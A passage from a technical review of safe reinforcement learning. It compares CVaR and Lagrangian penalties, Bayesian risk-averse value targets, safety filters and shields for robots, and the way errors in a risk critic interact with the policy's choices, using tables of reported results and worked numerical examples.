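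$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0.80 for the worst half of outcomes and 1.75 for the worst tenth. The actor then maximises $Q_r - \kappa\,\Gamma_\alpha$, where $\kappa$ is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts.

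The normal distribution can be a poor fit for rare accidents. The policy in the budget example has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and zero otherwise, so its mean cost is 25 and its standard deviation is 75. The formula gives a CVaR of 25 + 1.75 × 75, or about 157, but the true CVaR is 250. A later version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of the cost distribution instead, which avoids this error if the critic learns them well.

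*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises WCSAC for adjusting its multiplier using the critic's risk estimate. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and the agent violates the constraint. The paper's own method instead uses the CVaR of the costs in actual episodes. The critic's errors therefore don't affect the multiplier, but this CVaR averages only the worst ten of the last hundred episodes, so it is noisy and slow to react.

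### Costs during and after training

An agent can have many accidents during training and still end with a low violation rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) therefore reports the number of violations during training separately from the finished policy's violation rate. Many comparisons of penalty methods report only one of the two.

*Saute RL* (2022) makes a rare comparison based on training data, using the Car Goal task, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The methods include an ordinary Lagrangian method, a PID version and one that penalises CVaR. CPO limits each policy update so that the expected cost stays near the budget. Sauté RL, the paper's own method, adds the remaining share of the budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. The 90% quantile is the cost that nine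 out of ten cases do not exceed.

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary Lagrangian method had almost as high a cost as using no constraint. PID control lowered the mean cost slightly, but its worst cases had the highest costs of any method. The paper reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions even after considerable tuning, which casts some doubt on how far the results of Stooke and colleagues apply to other implementations. Penalising the tail reduced the mean cost by about 95% compared with no constraint, yet one case in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. All six methods had similar task results.

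*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also combines reward penalties with extra information in the state. Under a CVaR constraint, its method had similar costs to WCSAC and higher scores in most environments. The paper attributes the higher scores to improvements in the reward learner, so they are not evidence that its penalty works better.

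The most detailed recent comparison measures finished policies only. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. They called a policy tail-safe if this average was within the budget of 25. On PointGoal1, where a point-shaped robot has to reach goals among hazards, the results were:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Cost of the worst tenth |
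|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the five methods exceeded even the budget on mean cost, the constraint they were designed to meet. CPO met it but earned very little reward, and its worst episodes still had costs more than five times the budget. On two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs 10 to 18 times the budget.

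Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint in tasks with many hazards: a reachability critic, the unspent budget as part of the state, a multiplier driven by the worst recent episodes, and a critic that estimates the tail for each action. None worked on PointGoal1. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. The version with the unspent budget in the state follows Sauté RL, so that method's good result on Car Goal did not carry over to this task.

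Results were very different for robots that had to run under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, their version of an earlier method with an ensemble of distributional critics. Its actor maximises the average predicted return minus $\lambda$ times the average predicted CVaR, with $\lambda$ fixed for each task. While collecting data, the agent also shifts its actions towards those with an optimistic estimate of reward and cost. Each entry in the next table gives the return, followed by the cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

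| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper (running) | 2,877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

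OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four running tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The tail penalty does not explain this success, because the policies remained tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the mean cost on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter budget also produced safe policies, though that comparison had only one run per setting. WCSAC was safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Hopper or Walker2d.

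Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the task matters more than the form of the penalty. A runner can nearly always stay below the speed limit and still earn a high return. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes earned almost nothing or were rare. On PointButton1, where a robot must press buttons among hazards, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe. A penalty can favor safe episodes, but the policy must also be able to produce them reliably. In a test with one run per setting, increasing the hazards on PointGoal1 from one to eight raised the cost of the worst tenth of episodes from 41 to 177 at almost the same return. With sixteen hazards, the return fell from about 27 to 6.8 and the cost rose to 397. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the results with two hazards did not fit the trend and no setting was tail-safe.

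The fixed weights ranged from 20 to 30 for the runners and from 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, mainly because the rewards differ so much in size. Tetteh and Fleming let the multiplier adjust automatically in a single run on Ant. The agent reached a return of 2,715 during training, but the final policy earned −628. One run is weak evidence, but it shows why an engineer might prefer a fixed weight when a simulator is available to find it.

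### Pessimism in the value target

All these penalties apply to estimated harm. A safety belief can also enter the objective through the agent's ignorance about the value of its actions. Yuhao Wang and Enlu Zhou developed a Q-learning algorithm of this kind in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023). The agent learned in a simulated environment and updated its belief with real data from a separate policy. Their *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent collect the real data itself. It uses the Dirichlet counts familiar from RCRL and changes the value target to

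$$y(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{p}\Big[\sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $p$ is a list of transition probabilities drawn from the agent's belief. For each plausible list, the algorithm calculates the expected value of the next state, and the target uses the average of the lowest of these values. An action with few observations has many plausible lists, some of which give low values, so its target is low.

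Wang and Zhou prove that this pessimism shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0, so the next state's value has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the target averages over the worst tenth of the belief, it lowers the expected next value by about $1.75 \times 0.4/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries of the action, which is 0.07 after 100 tries and 0.007 after 10,000.

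WCSAC also uses the factor 1.75, but multiplies it by the spread of the costs themselves, which does not shrink with more data. The Bayesian target protects the agent only against uncertainty that more data can remove. Once the delivery robot has learned that the shortcut has a 5% accident risk, the pessimism disappears, and the robot will take the shortcut if accidents do not lower its reward.

The experiments used Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with slippery ice and four holes. A player who falls into a hole gets out with a fixed probability at each attempt. Wang and Zhou measured regret, the value lost compared with the best policy. When attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, the agent that averaged over the worst 1% of its belief had the lowest regret. When they succeeded 60% or 80% of the time, averaging over the worst 20% was better, because the agent lost little by falling in and learned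 how easy it was to escape. Averaging over the worst 1% took 253 seconds of computation, compared with 34 for the worst 10% and 10 for a standard method that draws a single list from the belief and acts as if it were true.

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces CVaR with a quantile of the belief. A quantile below 50% makes the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, and one above 50% makes it optimistic. Both effects fade as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

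Even pessimism that fades with data can keep an agent from collecting that data. In RiverSwim, an agent starts at one end of a chain of states, near a small reward of 0.005, and has to swim against a current to reach a much larger reward at the other end. In the six-state version, an agent with a fixed quantile of 10% stayed near the start. With ten states, agents with fixed quantiles of 10%, 30% and 50% all stayed there. This is a milder form of the problem that froze the uninformed RCRL agent on the bridge.

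Song and colleagues therefore raise the quantile during training, and they raise it faster for rarely tried actions. In round $k$, the quantile for a state and action is

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{1 - \delta\, v_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\;\; \underline{\alpha}\Big\}$$

where $v_k$ is the number of tries relative to the average over all states and actions, $\underline{\alpha}$ is the lowest permitted quantile and $\delta$ sets how strongly the quantile depends on the number of tries. With $\delta = 1$, an action with an average number of tries is at the lowest quantile in round 4 and at 47% in round 100. An action tried a tenth as often is already at 95% in round 100, so the agent has become very optimistic about it.

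This agent reached the far end of both rivers and had lower regret than an agent that drew a single list from its belief. It also had lower regret in a version of Frozen Lake with a shortcut that ended in a hole 70% or 90% of the time. Among the fixed quantiles, 30% generally did better than 50%, but the more pessimistic 10% was sometimes worse than 30%.

Song and colleagues explicitly distinguish their aim from safe exploration, because they guard against unreliable estimates, not danger in the environment. The schedule eventually encourages the agent to retry a rare action, whether the agent overlooked it or avoided it as dangerous. Song and colleagues also prove that regret over $T$ steps grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but this bound does not limit the number of accidents.

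These algorithms all learn transition probabilities. The algorithm in *Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) instead maintains a belief about the mean and higher moments of each action's return, so it needs no model of the environment. It scores an action by its mean return minus a weight times the standard deviation. This penalty is for randomness in the return, so it remains however much data the agent collects. When the agent is uncertain about an action's true score, the algorithm adds a bonus equal to the expected gain from learning that score.

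For example, suppose the best-known action has a certain score of 1 and another has a score of either 1.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. The second has an expected score of 0.8, but a 50% chance of being better by 0.5. Its bonus is 0.25, and the agent tries it because 0.8 + 0.25 exceeds 1. If its possible scores were 1.3 and 0.3, the bonus would be 0.15 and the agent would stay with the first action. In simulations of a risky control task, a learner that explored this way got better results than a similar learner without a Bayesian belief. However, the bonus depends only on what the agent could gain from the information, so an action that could cause a serious accident can still get a large bonus.

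## Does filtering during training cost performance?

Unlike a penalty, a filter prevents the agent from taking some actions, and many researchers expect this to lower the reward it can earn. An agent that cannot try certain actions may never discover the best way to do its task. A policy that does not account for the filter may also keep proposing actions that the filter changes, which can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the permitted range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) notes that projection does not generally give the best safe policy if the agent learned without accounting for it, but does not establish how large the loss is. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a filter can force the agent into safe but inferior behaviour in dangerous situations.

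*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter does not have to reduce performance in the long run. The agent can do as well as the best safe policy if the filter blocks only truly unsafe actions, never changes and stays in place after training. Most of the losses other researchers report occurred where one of these conditions did not hold.

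### The perfect filter

The theorem starts from a set of failure states, such as collisions, that the agent must never enter. In some other states, the agent has not failed yet but can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. Removing both kinds of state leaves $\Omega$, the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. Every state $s$ in $\Omega$ has at least one action after which all possible next states are also in $\Omega$. Let $A_\Omega(s)$ be the set of these actions.

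A perfect filter $F$ passes every action in $A_\Omega(s)$ unchanged and replaces any other action with one from $A_\Omega(s)$. It therefore intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of $\Omega$. The agent learns in the filtered environment.

The proof compares the best value that the agent can achieve in the filtered environment with the best value that a safe policy can achieve in the real one. For any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state,

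$$\max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,F(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, F(s,a)\big]\Big\} \;=\; \max_{b \in A_\Omega(s)}\Big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,b\big]\Big\}$$

The left side covers all proposals and the right side only safe actions. The two sides are equal because the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it and cannot execute an unsafe one. Suppose the delivery robot's three safe speeds are worth 5, 3 and 1, and the filter replaces both unsafe speeds with the safe speed worth 1. The five proposals are then worth 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the best is still 5.

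With a discount below 1, each side's equation for the optimal values has exactly one solution. The equations are the same, so the optimal values are too. A policy's return in the filtered environment is the return of the actions the agent executes, all of which are safe. So an optimal policy from the filtered environment, run through the same filter, is a best safe policy in the real one. The learned policy falls short of the best safe policy by no more than it falls short of the optimum in the filtered environment.

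This result holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. The choice can still affect how well an agent learns in practice, as Krasowski and colleagues found when they compared replacement with projection.

Apart from technical conditions on the state and action spaces, Oh and colleagues assume the following:

- $\Omega$ is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The environment's probabilities and rewards do not change, and the rewards are bounded.
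- A perfect filter exists and does not change.
- The learning algorithm meets its usual conditions for convergence in the filtered environment, such as sufficient exploration.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

The slippery bridge does not meet the theorem's first condition. No starting cell is safe forever, because the robot can slip in any direction from any cell, and enough slips can take it into an unsafe one. The theorem therefore does not apply to RCRL, even though RCRL's filter sped up learning on the bridge.

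The theorem also compares against the best safe policy. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that strict safety can itself reduce reward compared with unconstrained learning. For example, if the fastest route breaks the rules, even a perfect filter will slow the robot down.

### Goal and Circle

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, the car gets more reward the faster it drives along a circle inside a square wall. They trained the task policy with SAC and ran each method with five random seeds.

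The experiments used two filters. The value filter uses a learned safety value to classify an action as safe or unsafe, and switches to a fallback policy if the action is classified as unsafe. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car nearly stops within those steps, because a stationary car is known to be safe.

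The car had no violations in either task with the rollout filter, and it had some with the value filter, but fewer than with CPO or SAC alone. In the Goal task, the agents with filters and SAC alone had about the same return after 100,000 steps. CPO was well behind and caught up only with much longer training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and had a clearly higher return than the others after 150,000 steps.

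Every safe policy was also available to the agent without a filter, so its return was lower because it had not found the best one. The result does not show that a filter can improve on the best possible policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the Circle task encourages the agent to drive fast near a wall, and that the filter prevents many useless crashes. The effect is smaller in the Goal task, because the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway. In both tasks, a violation ended the episode for the agent with SAC alone, so the experiment does not measure how much return an agent could get if it could crash without ending the episode.

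The count of zero violations also leaves out the training of the filter. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy and the safety value beforehand in the simulator for two million steps, which is 20 times the training budget of the Goal task and 13 times that of the Circle task. The comparison omits any crashes in those steps, as well as violations from the trial runs in which they chose the value filter's threshold.

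The rollout filter still needs a simulator afterwards. It simulates up to 100 steps per decision, so the 100,000 steps of the Goal task can require ten million additional simulated steps. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a task without accidents once a good filter exists, but not that it can do so from the start. The filter is easier to justify if several task policies share it, which is possible as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure states stay the same.

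### When the filter is too strict

The rollout filter is safe but stricter than necessary, since it also blocks actions after which the current fallback policy could not stop the car but a better one could. A small grid shows how such strictness can reduce performance. The robot starts at S, has to reach G and must not enter the pit P. It moves one cell at a time, always in the direction it chooses. The cells marked x are safe but next to the pit.

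```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  x  .  .  .
.  .  x  P  x  .  .
S  .  .  x  .  .  G
```

A perfect filter blocks only moves into P, so the robot can go straight along the bottom row in six moves. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.9, this route is worth $0.9^5$, or 0.59. A stricter filter that also blocks the cells marked x forces the robot through the top row, which takes twelve moves and is worth 0.31. Q-learning with the stricter filter converges to this longer route, so more training will not recover the shorter one. If the grid had no top row, the stricter filter would prevent the robot from reaching the goal.

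A strict filter does not reduce performance if it still allows the best safe route. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid without slipping into lava. Two filters, both derived from a model of the grid, used risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Agents with either filter reached a high reward early and had few violations, while an agent without a filter reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. Both filters allow some risk, so the theorem does not cover them, but the stricter one evidently still allowed a good route.

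Learned filters can easily be too strict because they depend on a particular policy or on limited data. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on filters with a backup policy, criticises Recovery RL for this. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the current task and recovery policies together, so it may block actions that a better recovery policy could still recover from. In the gravity task of Brorholt and colleagues, agents earned less with the learned shield than with one based on the true probabilities. Excessive caution is a likely reason, though the learned shield also kept changing during training.

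### When the filter changes

When the filter changes, the filtered environment changes too, so values the agent learned earlier can become wrong. Suppose the grid starts with the strict filter, which keeps the robot in place when it tries to enter a cell marked x. In the bottom row, just left of the x, moving right is then worth 0.28 and turning back towards the detour is worth 0.31. If the filter later opens the cell, moving right is worth 0.73, but the robot's table still contains 0.28, so a robot that has stopped exploring will keep turning back.

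Performance can recover if the filter eventually stops changing and the agent keeps exploring, because Q-learning can converge from any starting values. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a filter that changes only in distinct steps, so the agent learns in a stable environment between updates. The algorithm proposes a new safe region from one set of data, tests it on a separate set, and keeps the old filter unless the new one passes.

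Many learned filters change much more often. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for a perfect filter, but FAITH's own filter learns alongside the task policy, so the proof does not apply to it. FAITH's good results suggest that a changing filter does not always ruin performance, but the theorem cannot be used to predict when it will.

### The same optimum can be harder to reach

Even with a fixed filter, a learning algorithm may not find the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that the optimal values are the same whether the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In experiments on four tasks, with seven training runs per setting, the two approaches could still give very different results. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the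 policy, but not when it was part of the environment. With A2C, which learns a stochastic policy, the two approaches performed equally well.

Penalising the distance between proposed and executed actions solved most of these problems. But a penalty changes the objective, so the theorem no longer guarantees the best safe policy for the original reward. In a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, every penalty slightly lowered A2C's return.

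Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured benefits and costs on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with position limits 5% tighter than the path itself. Their filter uses a model of the drone to check 20 steps ahead and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. They trained PPO with and without this filter, with five seeds per setting, and tested each policy from 100 starting points.

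The filtered agents also received a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction and started every episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. One of the ordinary agents in the table received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
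| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to an ordinary policy after training lowered its return by about 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of these, so much of the loss occurred because the policy had not learned to account for the filter. The position limits themselves may explain the other 8 points. The best filtered agent's return was less than 2% higher than that of the agent penalized for violations, a small difference next to the standard deviation of about 14. With $\alpha = 100$, the penalty for corrections was so high that the benefit almost disappeared.

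The advantage in learning speed was larger. With the filter and safe starting states, the agents reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so training took roughly twice as long in this fast simulator. In a slower, more realistic simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew policies from that simulator on a real drone, five times each with the filter on. The agent trained with the filter and $\alpha = 1$ scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for the ordinary agent and 311.7 for one with a violation penalty.

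### Taking the filter away

In the same experiment, removing the filter cut the return of the agent with $\alpha = 1$ from 214.1 to 31.2. As in the earlier two-action example, training behind a filter gives a policy little incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, and the penalty was apparently too small to change that. The agent with $\alpha = 10$ kept its return without the filter because the penalty had trained it to avoid corrections, but it still broke the limits.

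In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) want to remove the filter because a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare and noisy sensors. Their filter limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, and their penalty lowers the reward when the policy proposes an action that the filter would change. They first tested the filter and the penalty on a point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the success rates in 1,000 random environments.

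| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained without any protection. Adding the penalty fixed this, but an agent trained with the penalty alone did almost as well, so the filter added little to what the agent could do on its own. It added somewhat more when random disturbances affected the agent's movements, where the combination succeeded 91.7% of the time and the penalty alone 87.6%. The filter also kept the agent safe during training. Yang and colleagues then used the combination on a real humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter.

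A penalty for blocked actions does not always prepare an agent to act without its filter. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a game with two snakes in which agents received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. With the filter off, an agent trained without it did better than all those trained with it. The paper suggests that blocking an action well before a collision makes it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is. With the filter on, all the agents performed about equally well, whether or not they had trained with it.

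*ShieldNN* (2020) reports a different kind of loss. Simulated cars that trained with an obstacle filter hit the curb more often, both in training and in later tests, than a car that trained without one. A filter that only keeps a car away from obstacles may well steer it towards other hazards. The theorem covers those hazards only if the designer has defined them as failures.

### Adding the filter too late

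The opposite mismatch is to train without a filter and add one afterwards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using games between two simulated four-legged robots. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to be the first to reach the line behind its opponent. In the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends until time runs out. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

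S2C first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies with this filter and keeps it in place during the games. With perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is provably also an equilibrium among safe policies. The argument is the same as for a single agent. If a player could do better by switching to another safe policy, it could have proposed that policy's actions in the filtered game, and the filter would have let them through.

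S2C won 76.5% of its symmetric games and played 90.0% of them without a violation. For asymmetric games, the figures were 77.5% and 87.9%. The table gives the same two percentages, in the same order, for four other methods, first without a filter and then with S2C's filter added after training. All figures are averages over five seeds.

| Training method | Symmetric: no filter | Symmetric: filter added | Asymmetric: no filter | Asymmetric: filter added |
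|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 / 84.2 | 51.3 / 87.6 | 68.1 / 69.7 | 46.0 / 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 / 75.9 | 53.5 / 89.2 | 51.4 / 68.9 | 41.6 / 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 / 65.3 | 40.5 / 84.3 | 22.3 / 46.9 | 30.6 / 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 / 69.1 | 44.6 / 91.5 | 63.0 / 67.6 | 49.5 / 75.7 |

Adding the filter late made the robots safer in seven of the eight comparisons but lowered their win rate in four. In the worst case, the win rate of the best of these methods in the asymmetric game fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, with no gain in safety. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter, so it intervened often and disrupted their play.

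These results strongly favour training with the filter over adding it later. They are weaker evidence that safety doesn't reduce performance, because a violation loses the game, so a safer robot wins more often simply by avoiding violations. S2C also benefited from its filter's training, which was in addition to the training all the methods received. Even with the filter, about one game in ten included a violation.

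On a real robot playing against a human, S2C scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten defences. The method that ends episodes at a violation scored in five attacks and defended successfully in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few trials.

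## What goes wrong when the risk estimate and the policy shape each other's data?

The proof that a filter need not reduce performance assumes that the filter never changes. But a filter that relies on a safety critic changes if the critic learns during training. The critic also influences its own data, because the filter uses its estimates to decide which actions the agent may try, and the critic then learns from the actions the agent tried. As the task policy improves, it reaches states that the critic has never seen, so a critic that was accurate for an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one.

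If the estimated risk of an action is too high, the filter blocks the action, so no new data arrive to correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps taking the action until something goes wrong.

### False alarms that nothing corrects

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a belief about a ramp equivalent to having seen 1 fall in 100 tries. The mean risk is 0.01, which just meets the filter's threshold of 0.01. The robot takes the ramp for the first time and falls, which raises the mean to 2/101, or about 0.0198. It would need 99 more tries without a fall to bring the mean back to 2/200, or 0.01. But the filter blocks the ramp while the mean is above the threshold, so the ramp stays closed for the rest of training.

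The ramp may have been acceptable. If the true risk is 0.5%, half of what the threshold allows, the chance of at least one fall in the first 99 tries is still 39%, and one fall in that period is enough to close the ramp for good. A stronger prior with the same mean doesn't help, because although a fall raises the mean less, the robot needs just as many safe tries to undo it. With 10 falls in 1,000 imagined tries, one fall raises the mean only to 0.011, but it still takes 99 safe tries to bring it back down to 0.01. The ramp can stay open after a fall if the prior mean is far enough below the threshold. For example, with a prior of 1 fall in 200 imagined tries, one fall raises the mean from 0.005 to 0.00995.

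Psychologists call the same pattern the hot stove effect. People who avoid something after a bad experience never find out that it was better than they thought. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect also occurs when a bad impression leads to fewer tries rather than complete avoidance. A risk penalty should therefore produce a milder version of the problem, since it makes the policy choose some actions less often without ruling them out. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the mechanism for any procedure that favours options with good results so far. Further tries correct the average of an option that had early good luck, but an option that had early bad luck gets few tries, so its average stays too low.

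The RCRL robot that stood still beside the edge of the bridge was an extreme case. A neural network can do better than separate counts, because safe tries of similar ramps also lower its risk estimate for the closed ramp. But one unlucky fall can just as easily raise the network's estimate for every ramp that looks similar.

A risk estimate that is too low does get corrected, but only through falls. Suppose the robot starts with the more generous prior of 1 fall in 200 tries, but the true risk on this ramp is 5%. The first fall comes after 20 tries on average and brings the mean estimate to about 0.009, so the filter still allows the ramp. It usually takes a second fall, after about 40 tries, for the filter to block it. The prior that keeps a good ramp open after one unlucky fall therefore leads to an additional fall on a bad one.

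### Why a reward-seeking policy finds the errors

Suppose the robot has twenty actions in some state, each with a true risk of 0.02, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.006. With a threshold of 0.01, the filter should block all twenty. An action passes by mistake if its estimate is at least 1.67 standard deviations too low, which has a probability of 4.8%. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

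$$1 - (1-0.048)^{20} \approx 62\%$$

A policy that proposed actions at random would get a dangerous one past the filter in 4.8% of its attempts. A policy that learns from reward behaves differently if the dangerous actions earn more reward than the safe alternative. It tries all twenty, and if the filter lets one through, it learns to propose that one every time. In 62% of such states it ends up taking a dangerous action on every visit, so the same critic lets through about thirteen times as many dangerous actions. Optimisation turns random errors in the risk estimate into systematic ones, because the policy learns to choose the actions whose risk is underestimated. With continuous actions, it has far more than twenty candidates.

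This bias can exist in the same critic as the hot stove effect, which makes estimates too cautious. Risk estimates for blocked actions stay too high because the agent never tries those actions. The policy prefers other actions partly because their estimated risk is low, so it tends to favor actions whose risk is underestimated.

A penalty has the same weakness, because it pushes the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose cost is underestimated. Gao and colleagues found such underestimates in two constrained algorithms. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which SAC with a Lagrangian penalty also severely underestimated its costs and satisfied its constraints poorly.

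Reward critics make similar errors, but these often do less damage. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that an error in a reward critic doesn't matter as long as the critic still ranks the actions correctly. If every estimated return is 10 too high, the agent makes the same choices. A cost critic must also estimate the actual amount correctly, because the algorithm compares that estimate with a fixed budget.

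Both papers therefore train an ensemble of cost critics and use an upper bound instead of the mean. If the filter adds one standard deviation of the error, 0.006, to each estimate, the chance that at least one of the twenty dangerous actions passes falls from 62% to about 7%. But an acceptable action with a true risk of 0.005 then passes only 43% of the time, down from 80%. *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges that the bound narrows the set of permitted policies. If the critic learns during training, the extra rejections can also become permanent false alarms.

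Adding the same cost everywhere may not make the agent safer. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing their memory-based cost, which rises only near states that have proved unsafe, with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered performance, and the agent violated its constraint more often with 5 than with 3. A plausible reason is that a constant adds as much cost in safe states as in dangerous ones. The memory-based cost brought the estimates close to the true costs. In four tasks where robots run under a speed limit, agents trained with it stayed within the budget throughout training, over six runs per method.

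### Data that miss the actions that matter

The calculation with twenty actions assumes that all errors are the same size. In practice, errors are largest for actions on which the critic has little data, and the task may require those actions. For example, the robot arm of Nakamura and colleagues has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, but a critic trained only on data from a cautious policy has few examples of grasping and lifting.

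To fix this, they have the cautious policy generate half of the training episodes and the task policy the other half. The episodes run in a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras will see, so the robot spills no sweets at this stage. Each episode starts from a recorded image and lasts only eight steps, because the model's predictions become unreliable over longer periods. However, the model is trained on 735 trajectories recorded on the real robot, and the system still needs images of spills to learn what a failure looks like.

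A test on the real arm isolates the effect of the mixed data. The robot held the bag by its closed end and tried to lift it diagonally. Without a filter, this always spilled the sweets. The filter trained on mixed data removed the dangerous part of the movement and slid the bag along the table. With a filter trained only on data from the cautious policy, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The paper shows ten runs per filter, so 20% may mean only two spills.

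The better-known result, a rise in safe pickups from 38% to 80%, is weaker evidence about the data because the gain came from smoother corrections. Every filter in that comparison prevented all spills in 60 attempts, including a simple switching filter that used the same critic. But the robot stalled in 62% of its attempts with the switching filter and in 20% with the new one.

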